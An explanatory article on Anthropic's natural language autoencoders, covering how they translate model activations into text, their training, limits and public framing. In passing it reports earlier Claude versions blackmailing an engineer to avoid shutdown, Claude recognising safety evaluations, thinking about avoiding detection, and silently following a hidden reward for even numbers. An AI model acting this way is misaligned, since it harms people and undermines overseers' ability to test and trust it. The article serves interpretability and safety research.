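# Anthropic's May 2026 release of Natural Language Autoencoders: the Neuronpedia demo and the public reception

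## What a natural language autoencoder is and where it came from

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that translates the internal numbers of another language model, the target model, into English and back. The first, the activation verbalizer, takes a list of these numbers and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method on 7 May 2026 in a technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), and a shorter post for the general public.

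Neuronpedia is a public website, run by Johnny Lin and collaborators, where people can look at the internals of language models without writing code. For the release, Anthropic and Lin's team added an explorer that runs NLAs on several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Safety researchers care about this because a model's answer, and even its written reasoning, may leave out things that shaped the answer. An English readout of the model's internals would help a great deal if it were accurate. Whether readers should treat the readout as a report of what the model is thinking depends mostly on how Anthropic trains the method's two halves.

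### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. It does arithmetic on these lists, which are called vectors, and converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The model does this arithmetic on each token in successive steps called layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes how each token position has one running vector, usually several thousand numbers wide, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding. In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions, a second block of computation transforms the information at each position, and both add their results to the vector.

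For NLAs, an activation is the value of the running vector at one token and one layer. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 activations, or about 92,000 numbers. Current models are much bigger. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model for which *VERS* (2026) describes a home-made NLA, has 2,048 numbers in each activation.

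These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a given token can hold information about that token and everything before it, but only predictions about what comes later. Besides the token's identity, it can hold the topic, tone and language of the text, who seems to be speaking, and which words are likely to follow.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) calls recording activations trivial and contrasts it with reading a model's intermediate states like a sentence, which nobody can reliably do. Part of the difficulty is that concepts do not seem to be stored in single numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation, a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number helps represent many of them.

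### What earlier tools gave and what they left to the reader

The oldest shortcut is the logit lens. A researcher takes an activation from the middle of the model, skips the remaining layers, and converts it straight into next-token probabilities. This gives a ranked list of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method takes little compute, but such a list is a poor way to express a thought like "the user seems to be testing me".

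Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) go further, and NLAs take half of their name from them. An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input. An encoder turns the input into a code, a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input, and training reduces the difference between the two. Designers restrict the code so that the network can't just copy the input. An SAE allows only a few entries of the code to be active at once, so it has to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Many of these vectors, called features, match something recognisable, such as a city, a programming error or flattery.

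The SAE does not name its features, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that training rewards an SAE only for reconstruction, so unreadable features would score just as well. A person or another model has to read the passages that activate a feature most and write a label for what they share. Researchers test a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active, but a label can pass that test by capturing something that is only correlated with what the feature does. The dictionary also has gaps, and nobody can tell in advance where they are.

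An attribution graph connects features into a proposed explanation of one particular answer. In the standard example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model produced "Austin". To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best standard available, because the test does not depend on the explanation and could have refuted it. But it takes a lot of skilled work for every prompt, and the features belong to a substitute model that researchers train to imitate the original.

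A third approach uses a language model to interpret activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In the showcase example, the target model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints for a secret word without stating it, and the oracle extracted the word from its activations. However, oracles need training examples with known answers, and few facts about a model's internals are known. They also need a question. Researchers can't ask about something they don't yet suspect, and a pointed question gives the oracle clues for guessing the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to falsify and confidently made up details when pressed, and that many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. Fraser-Taliente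 and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the question shifted scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

Anthropic concedes in its public post, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that SAEs and attribution graphs produce complex outputs that trained researchers still have to interpret. An NLA keeps the autoencoder's training signal, which requires no questions or labelled answers, but replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English.

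### Who came up with it

At least three groups arrived at this idea separately. In 2023, AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt wrote an unpublished proposal for a similar architecture, which they called a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit it as independent work in their acknowledgements, and add that Roger gave advice and contributed ideas early in the NLA project. Kantamneni, a lead author on the NLA paper, later wrote in an online comment that the team are fans of the proposal.

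Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method while he was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers on safety projects. The paper has twenty authors, and much of their work went into scaling the method to production Claude models.

Meanwhile, Slava Chalnev built something very similar without knowing of Anthropic's project. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* uses an idea from machine translation, that translating a sentence into another language and back should roughly recover the original. Chalnev took activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. A "decoder", which does the job of Anthropic's verbalizer, described each activation in up to 128 tokens of text, and an "encoder" turned the description back into a vector. Training began with a supervised warm-up on about 50,000 examples, followed by 4,000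 steps of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the decoder wrote four candidate descriptions of each activation, which were scored by how well the encoder recovered the activation from them. A reader commented under the post that "Natural Language Autoencoder" would be another logical name for the technique.

Chalnev was lukewarm about the results. The descriptions often had the right topic and structure but the wrong details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the decoder wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. On six yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text was positive or negative, a linear probe (a simple statistical classifier that reads the raw activation) beat the text descriptions every time. For sentiment at the last token, the probe scored 88.5% and the descriptions 72.5%. In an arithmetic test, a probe could read the first digit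 of a two-digit answer from the activation with perfect accuracy, while the decoder got the first digit right about half the time and never got the whole number right. The activation therefore contained information that the text left out. This was a small setup with lightweight fine-tuning, and it would be unfair to apply its numbers to Anthropic's much larger NLAs. But the two methods have the same logic, and Chalnev's explanation of what can go wrong applies to both.

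Anthropic was using NLAs before it told the public how they worked. Before releasing a model, its staff audit it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. They used NLAs in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, for example to find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) had described NLAs as common in pre-deployment audits. (Mossing also co-wrote the original paper.) The family of similar tools has grown too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups NLAs and activation oracles as "activation verbalisers", which put a monitored model's activations into words.

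### Three copies of one model

To build an NLA, researchers start with three copies of the same language model. The first, called the target model, stays frozen and is used only to produce activations from text. The second becomes the activation verbalizer and the third the activation reconstructor. Using copies makes sense because a copy starts with much of the machinery that produced the activation, which gives it some chance of learning to interpret it.

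The researchers use a single layer, which for the Claude NLAs in the main experiments is about two-thirds of the way through the model. An NLA therefore has no direct access to anything the model encodes only at other layers, and the choice of layer can determine what appears in the text. The researchers also rescale every activation to length 1 for numerical stability, so only its direction matters.

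The verbalizer receives its activation through a fixed written prompt. The prompt tells it that it is a meticulous AI researcher investigating activation vectors, and that it should describe the vector's semantic content in four or five text snippets. A placeholder token marks where the vector should appear. Normally the model would look up that token's embedding, but the software replaces the embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer therefore processes the activation as if it were a very unusual word in the prompt. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and that answer is called the explanation. In this literature, "explanation" is a technical label and does not imply that the text is correct.

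The choice of constant matters, and for the open-weight models Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set it to roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. This makes the inserted vector far longer than a normal embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches the depth where the network can interpret it, but they did not study this carefully. Replacing the constant with a learned transformation worked slightly better in informal trials.

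The verbalizer samples its words at random from its probabilities, so it will produce a different text each time it runs on the same activation.

The reconstructor works in the other direction, using a copy of the model with every layer above the chosen one removed. It places the explanation in a short fixed prompt that presents it as a summary of some text, runs the truncated model on that prompt, and takes the activation at the last token. Šekrst and Geld explain that this activation comes from a model that has just read a description, whereas the target comes from a model partway through the original passage, and the two kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space. A final learned step maps the vector from the first region to the second by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant vector, which produces the reconstructed activation.

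The reconstructor never sees the original text or the original activation. Whatever it knows about them has to come through the English.

### The loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For an NLA it is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one: subtract the two lists entry by entry, square the differences, and add them up. (Dividing by the length of the list gives the mean squared error, which differs only by a constant factor.) Written out,

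$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation, $z$ is an explanation that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor makes out of that explanation. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs stand for averages, over many activations from a large body of text and over the different explanations that the verbalizer might write for each.

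### The warm start

Before minimising this loss, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the models through a stage of ordinary supervised training, which they call the warm start. When they tried starting from plain copies of the target model instead, training was unstable. The verbalizer had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense.

The researchers cut each text snippet off at a random point and record the target model's activation at the final token. They then give the snippet to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask for a description. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later test of this stage, puts the number of snippets at about 500,000.

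The prompt to Claude explains that a language model has to predict what comes after the snippet. It asks for the four or five features most important for that prediction, rather than a summary, with a focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text stops. Claude should put the most important feature first and describe each in about five to fifteen words. The prompt suggests considering things such as an unclosed bracket, a list with only two of its three promised items, the genre of the document, or a speaker whom someone has just interrupted. The last feature must describe the very end of the snippet. The whole answer may run to 150 or 200 words.

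One snippet in the paper comes from a history of Korea's Joseon dynasty and breaks off midway through the dynasty's name, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's description begins with the need to complete the name. It then covers the narrative, which is moving to a cabinet meeting the next day, and the chronicle's formal style, before returning to the truncated word.

Claude is given the snippet but not the activation, so what it writes is an informed guess about what a language model might represent internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" to bring the verbalizer close to its eventual task, and that it introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly web-style text and few chats, reasoning that Claude has less to second-guess when the text contains no assistant whose motives it could imagine. They did not study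 how well this worked.

Claude's descriptions in this stage were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the verbalizers still write in that format at the end of training.

### Training the two halves together

Claude provides no more descriptions after the warm start. The main stage of training repeats a cycle many times. The software draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes several explanations for each. The reconstructor turns every explanation into a vector. Training then adjusts both halves to reduce the loss, which requires a different method for each half.

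The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. It takes the explanation as input and outputs a vector, and the correct answer is the original activation. Because the vector consists of continuous numbers, calculus can be used to work out how to change each of the reconstructor's parameters to bring the vector a little closer to the activation. Training takes one such step per batch.

That does not work for the verbalizer, because words come in whole units. Nobody can make the word "rabbit" two per cent more like "mouse" and see whether the loss falls. Chalnev tried a standard mathematical approximation that gets around this and had not managed to make it work. The usual answer is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. The verbalizer's score is the reconstruction error with a minus sign in front:

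$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

For the open-weight models, Anthropic used a common variant called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. In Bazzani and Mossing's replication on Qwen3-8B, for instance, the verbalizer writes eight explanations of one activation, and each is scored only by how close the reconstructor gets to the original when using it. If three explanations score above the group's average and five score below it, training makes texts like the three more likely and texts like the five less likely.

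Within each step, the two updates are independent. The verbalizer's update uses scores from a fixed reconstructor, and the reconstructor's update uses a fixed set of explanations. Over many steps, though, each adapts to the other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two changes to the plain recipe. First, they reward the negative logarithm of the error instead of the negative error. They introduced the logarithm because Gemma 3 27B, one of the open-weight models, occasionally produces enormous activations that would otherwise dominate training. That reason no longer applied once they began rescaling every activation to length 1. Informal tests suggest that dropping the logarithm would slow training somewhat but give better-written explanations at the same reconstruction quality.

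The second change, which has more to do with the text users read, is a penalty for drifting away from the warm start. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It compares the probabilities that the verbalizer now assigns to its words with those that the warm-started verbalizer would have assigned. The penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, discourages bizarre phrasing even when that phrasing gets excellent reconstruction scores. This keeps the text fluent, but by holding the verbalizer near a style of writing that came from Claude's guesses.

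### Fraction of variance explained

A raw reconstruction error says little by itself, because it depends on how spread out the activations were to begin with. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average of all activations. The denominator is the error from ignoring the explanation and returning this average every time. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than always returning the average, and an FVE of 1 means it recovers the activations perfectly.

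Suppose the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.80 from their mean, and the reconstructions lie at an average squared distance of 0.24 from the originals. Dividing 0.24 by 0.80 gives 0.30, and subtracting that from 1 gives an FVE of 0.70. The English text therefore contains enough information to reduce the error by 70% compared with always guessing the mean.

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which in the example would be an error of around 0.52. Joint training raised the FVE of the paper's Claude NLAs to between 0.6 and 0.8. Progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. At that rate, longer training alone is not a practical way to reach an FVE of 1.

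A score of "70% explained" comes from comparing one list of numbers with another. This doesn't involve checking any sentence of the explanation against the text that the target model was reading, let alone against what the model was doing with that text, so the score does not mean that the explanation is 70% correct.

### Why the text need not be true, or even readable

The explanation $z$ appears in the loss only as a channel between the two halves. No term in the loss measures whether $z$ is accurate, makes sense, or is in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to have any semantic relation to the activation.

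Reconstruction could be excellent even if a reader who took the verbalizer's explanations at face value would learn nothing true about the model. For example, a verbalizer could respond to every legal passage with a soup recipe and to every chemistry passage with a weather report, varying the ingredients and temperatures with the details of the passage. Because the reconstructor trains on whatever the verbalizer writes, it would learn that leek soup goes with contract law and onion soup with divorce.

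One real failure of this kind is the use of a private code. In early experiments without a warm start, some of Anthropic's runs drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers think that with enough further training, even an NLA given a warm start would probably do the same, although they have not seen it happen. Another failure is copying. If the verbalizer can infer the original passage from the activation, it can write the passage down. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model, then reads the passage and reaches nearly the same state. Complete copying is impossible in Anthropic's setup because the explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts, but explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the passage.

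Chalnev raises a further problem that I would put among the most awkward, because the resulting text looks so good.

The verbalizer is itself a capable language model. When a researcher uses it to check how far the target model has got with a calculation, the verbalizer may recover the question from the activation, solve it, and report the result. The researcher will then credit the target model with an answer it had not yet reached, because the text alone does not show which model computed it.

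Šekrst and Geld make the general point that identifying a state differs from describing it. A successful reconstruction proves that the text contained enough information to pick out the activation, but a library shelf mark also picks out a book without describing its plot. Chalnev had measured how well the text identifies activations. Given 1,000 activations, the round trip through text led back to the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took that as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

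*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also demonstrates directly that FVE is a poor measure of honesty. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. One had the normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement about the snippet false. The NLA that began with falsehoods finished at an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, and was still writing falsehoods. Claude had kept quoting the last word of each snippet correctly despite its instructions, which may explain much of that NLA's score. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model.

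The explanations of a normal NLA resemble sensible descriptions mostly because they start out that way. Chalnev expected the training signal to reinforce whatever habit the warm-up had created. If the text begins as description, the other half learns to reconstruct from descriptions, so descriptions keep being rewarded. The KL penalty pushes in the same direction, and the limit on length probably helps as well, since words that do not vary with the activation take up room that useful words could fill. These are reasons to expect some truth in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that explanations became more informative as training went on, but they do not guarantee accuracy. Anyone who wants accurate text may have to reward accuracy separately, as Bazzani and Mossing did in November 2026 by having a second model grade the verbalizer's claims.

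### What it costs

Training an NLA takes a lot of computing power because two full language models have to go through reinforcement learning together. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, or about 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. It raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An NLA seems to work on other versions of the same target model, so researchers may not need a new one after every round of fine-tuning.

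Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, so in practice someone has to choose which tokens to examine. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so reading all of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that about the practical limit for reading a transcript in full, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. They also rule out running NLAs on every token during a model's training, though SAEs or linear probes might need little enough compute for that.

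## What Anthropic published on 7 May 2026: the post, the video and the thread

Anthropic published the same research in several forms on 7 May and worded it differently in each. The technical paper is for people who work on interpretability and contains formulas, appendices and full prompts. Its title includes the phrase "Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations" (an LLM is a large language model, and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplied correct answers). The post on Anthropic's website, *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text*, covers the main results in a few pages for readers with no technical background. A short YouTube video explains the idea to viewers who may not read either, and a thread on X announced the work to Anthropic's followers there.

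The rest of the release is for people who want to try the method. Anthropic published training code on GitHub and trained NLAs for four open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The explorer on Neuronpedia requires no installation.

None of this gives outsiders an NLA for Claude, whose parameters Anthropic keeps private. The post and the video are almost entirely about Claude, so outsiders can test the method but can't repeat most of the experiments in the announcement. The released NLAs were also trained on a somewhat different mix of data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave chat data half the weight in reinforcement learning for the open models, whereas about 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary web text and documents. A visitor who sees an open-model NLA invent things learns something about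 the method, but not how often the Claude NLAs do the same.

### The video

The video starts with a safety test of whether Claude will blackmail an engineer. Anthropic tells Claude that the engineer intends to shut it down and replace it with a newer model, and gives it the engineer's private emails, which reveal an affair. According to *Anthropic’s Research* (2026), a machine-written video summary dated 15 May, earlier versions of Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail, while the current one declined.

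Anthropic could not tell from the answer why Claude declined, and the video likens this to being unable to read another person's mind. The video then introduces NLAs as a remedy, with a second Claude as the verbalizer and a third as the reconstructor. In *How to read an AI's thoughts before it speaks*, Benhima retells the video for programmers and adds that the rebuilt numbers did not match the originals at first, so Anthropic kept training the system until they matched much better.

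In a lighter example, someone asks Claude to count to 1,000 by hand, and the translated numbers contain a plan to decline politely. The video then returns to the blackmail test, where the translation includes the phrases "explicit manipulation" and "this is likely a safety evaluation". Anthropic presents this as a lesson about the limits of its own safety tests, and ends with the hope that the technique will help make models safer and more helpful.

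This describes the procedure accurately and clearly, but both retellings wrongly treat a close match between the numbers as confirmation that the translation was accurate. False text can also produce a close match. The account of training can also mislead viewers into thinking that training removed the early errors. Training did improve the match, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat as training went on.

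The blackmail test is also a slightly odd example to use for unspoken suspicion. Claude voices no suspicion in the transcript in Anthropic's post, but across the whole test it voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, which surprised the researchers.

The video has had at least three titles. The summary of 15 May calls it "Translating Claude's thoughts into language", while Benhima's undated post links to it as "AIs have hidden thoughts. What if we could read them?" A third version, "What if we could read Claude's hidden thoughts?", has also circulated. Anthropic may well have renamed the video, perhaps more than once, since YouTube lets a channel do so without changing the video's address. There is no dated record of a change, so the order of the titles is uncertain. The order matters because "hidden" suggests that Claude is keeping its thoughts from people, though thoughts can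 go unsaid for many other reasons.

### The same findings in different words

The table puts phrases from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next to phrases from Anthropic's post. The last column draws on the video's title, its YouTube description and the quotations in *Anthropic’s Research*.

| | Paper | Post | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Explanations of LLM Activations" | "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" | "Translating Claude's thoughts into language" (15 May) |
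| What activations are | "lists of raw numbers", "opaque to a human reader" | "like neural activity in the human brain, they encode Claude's thoughts" | Models "talk in words but think in numbers" |
| The blackmail test | Explanations "suggest the model is aware"; its "true belief is unobservable" | The explanation "reveals its suspicions" | "this is likely a safety evaluation" |
| Errors in the text | "confabulation", from the introduction onward | "NLA explanations can be wrong", near the end | Early mismatches, which training reduced |

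The thread's wording for what Claude translates falls between the paper's and the post's. In the thread, Anthropic described training Claude to translate its "activations". On its interpretability team's web page, it describes the same study as training Claude to "translate its thoughts".

The post compares a model's activations to brain activity, which neuroscientists can also record without knowing what it means. The comparison is useful up to a point, but the post leaves out a difference. A neuroscientist who decodes someone's brain activity can ask that person what they were thinking about and use the answer as a rough check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model a follow-up question and saw two problems. The question might prompt the model to work out something it had not worked out when it wrote its answer, and the model might not answer honestly.

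Anthropic's post also varies in how strongly it words the NLA findings. It says that NLAs "suggested" that two Claude models believed they were being tested, that explanations "show signs" of awareness, and that an NLA "revealed" Claude thinking about how to avoid detection. "Revealed" assumes that Claude really had the thought, whereas "suggested" leaves room for doubt. The post uses both kinds of verb within a few paragraphs, and nothing in it indicates that the evidence was stronger for the claims with stronger verbs.

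One sentence in the post makes a stronger claim than the paper does. Anthropic writes that on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming ability, NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems", which a reader of the post alone would naturally take as a fact about Claude's beliefs. The paper calls this measure "NLA-measured awareness", meaning how often a grading model finds signs of awareness in the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a measured awareness of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They recommend using the figure to compare tests or conditions, and call their rule for combining readings from many tokens arbitrary.

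The paper, like the post, sometimes states its claims without hedging. Its abstract describes "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", without qualifying this with "suggest". Elsewhere in the paper, explanations "show the model knows" that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers also thank Anthropic's communications team for supporting the public presentation of their work, so the two groups were in contact. The paper differs from the post mainly because the researchers say what they can't observe and then build tests around that problem.

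### The warnings in the post

Toward the end of the post, Anthropic clearly warns that NLA explanations can be wrong, and calls this their most important limitation. In its example, an explanation quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain it. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but Anthropic adds that the same problem could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to verify. Its staff therefore read explanations for their themes rather than for single claims, and try to confirm a finding by independent methods before they fully trust it.

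Anthropic also includes some smaller cautions. It reminds readers that its high-stakes tests are simulations, and describes an experiment on finding a model's hidden motivation as a toy case whose results it reads cautiously. Early on, it concedes that nobody knows what thoughts an activation "actually encodes", so nobody can check an explanation directly. This may be the most important sentence in the post, but Anthropic uses it to introduce the second half of the NLA, the reconstruction step, and many readers will have taken that step as the solution to the problem. At that point, though, the post only defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

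The main warning, that the text an NLA produces can be false, comes after all the results, under the heading "The future of NLAs". The opening describes the rabbit rhyme, the models that believed more than they let on and the model that was "internally thinking" about avoiding detection, all without this warning. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss confabulation in the introduction, right after summarising their case studies, and later give it its own section. Neither *Anthropic's Research* nor Benhima mentions a warning in the video that a finished translation can still be wrong, though even a short video had room for one sentence about it.

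### Phrases that were there from the start

Much of the language that later appeared in headlines was Anthropic's own. One of the post's section headings is "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say", and an essay about the release is titled *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. According to the essay, the video also frames the work as "mind reading" for AI. The phrase "read Claude's thoughts" appears in the post's first lines, though in a sentence about how hard this is. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic announces a method that produces text "we can read directly".

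Coverage began within an hour of the thread. Glitchwire's *Anthropic Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts For The First Time* (2026) is time-stamped 17:47 UTC on 7 May. The word "thoughts" in the headline came from Anthropic. "Hidden" may have come from the video, if it already had one of its other titles that afternoon, or from the post, which has a section on "hidden motivations". "For the first time" is harder to attribute to Anthropic, because the company names its earlier tools in the post's second paragraph and says near the end that it and many other researchers have explored similar techniques.

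Benhima goes beyond Anthropic's wording in a different way, describing a tool that reads Claude's thoughts "in real-time, before it speaks". The verbalizer is far slower than the model it describes. Benhima also infers that newer models passed the blackmail test at least partly because they knew it was a test. That may be true, but a reading of suspicion in a model that declined to blackmail does not show that suspicion was why it declined.

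### The dispute over "thoughts"

Anthropic had been using this vocabulary for over a year. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced an earlier set of tools in the same terms, and expressed the hope that knowing how models "think" would help people understand their abilities and check that they do what their developers intend. Anthropic used the vocabulary again in July 2026 for its next piece of work on Claude's internals. By then, Hugging Face's *J-Space* responded with a weary "Again?" to the news that Anthropic had managed to monitor Claude's thoughts.

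There is a reasonable case for calling activations "thoughts". An activation contains information that the model has worked out from the text so far, and some of that information affects what it writes next. English has no other short, everyday name for this. "Activation" is unfamiliar to most people, and "internal representation" isn't much clearer. We already talk about a computer's memory without supposing that it remembers as a person does, and "thought" can likewise describe what an activation does. This use of the word doesn't require Claude to have feelings or experiences. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), which reports on the July research, points out that Anthropic has not shown that it has either.

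The objection is that readers will picture a transcript of the model's thoughts. The quotations in the post and the video encourage this because they are in the first person and sound like inner speech, such as a scenario "designed to manipulate me" and a test of "whether I'll act harmfully". A complete explanation reads quite differently. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print for the rabbit couplet has five paragraphs, with openings such as "Recognizable joke template" and "Informal, playful poetry collection format", and its last paragraph analyses the final token. It reads like disjointed notes on a literary text, which is roughly what the warm start taught the verbalizer to write. The few lines that happen to sound like a thought make much better quotations than the notes around them.

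A transcript would also have one correct wording, whereas the verbalizer's text changes from run to run and may include inferences of its own.

It is also unclear how much of an activation should be called a thought. Activations encode grammar, style and the expected next word as well as anything more like deliberation. According to Axios, Anthropic's July research separates a small workspace that Claude uses for deliberate reasoning from a far larger volume of automatic computation. If that is right, much of what Anthropic called Claude's thoughts in May would not count as thoughts on this narrower view.

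Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that activations contain something that deserves to be called a thought, and the second is that the NLA's text reports it. A person can accept the first and doubt the second. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* separates a model's "verbal trace" from its "underlying state", and anyone who agrees with that distinction more or less holds this position, because an NLA explanation is also a verbal trace, produced by a different model. The title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" combines both claims, though the evidence for them is not equally good.

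In the rabbit couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, which also mentioned the white jacket. When they converted this change into a vector and added it to Claude's activation, the rhyme changed to match about half the time. So the rabbit in the text corresponded to something in the model that affected its output, and "Claude was thinking of a rabbit" is a fair enough description of that.

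## The experiments behind the announcement

The rabbit couplet experiment repeats an older one from Anthropic. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Using tools that predate NLAs, they found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6, which continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They ran an NLA on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

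### From rabbit to mouse

The explanation mentions a rabbit in every paragraph and suggests endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit", but it contains no plain statement that Claude plans to rhyme with "rabbit". It also has errors. Its last paragraph puts "rabbit" just before the line break, where the real text has "grab it", and another paragraph quotes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that isn't in the real text. The researchers inferred a plan because "rabbit" doesn't appear in the prompt but does appear in the answer.

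A line about a carrot would make most people think of a rabbit, and it could do the same to the language model that writes the explanations. The researchers' edit from rabbit to mouse tested whether Claude was using the idea too. They also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. Subtracting one resulting vector from the other gives a direction, $\Delta$, that represents the edit. Mistakes that the reconstructor makes on both versions largely cancel out. They then added this direction to Claude's real activation $h$, at the line break only and at the NLA's own layer:

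$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At this strength and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. One edited couplet compares the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse".

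Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly half. Some completions were incoherent, including one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat", and even counting both words, fewer than 80% of completions ended as the edit intended. A more direct intervention, replacing the activation with the reconstructor's version of the edited text, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the Opus NLA may be at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

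The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply make Claude more likely to write that word, whatever it had been planning. The researchers raise this objection themselves.

Anthropic's public post leaves out an experiment in which a user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. Claude always picks an odd number when that line is absent, but when it is present, Claude almost always picks an even one and never mentions the reward. The reward does appear in the NLA explanations, which also suggest that Claude suspects it is in an alignment evaluation.

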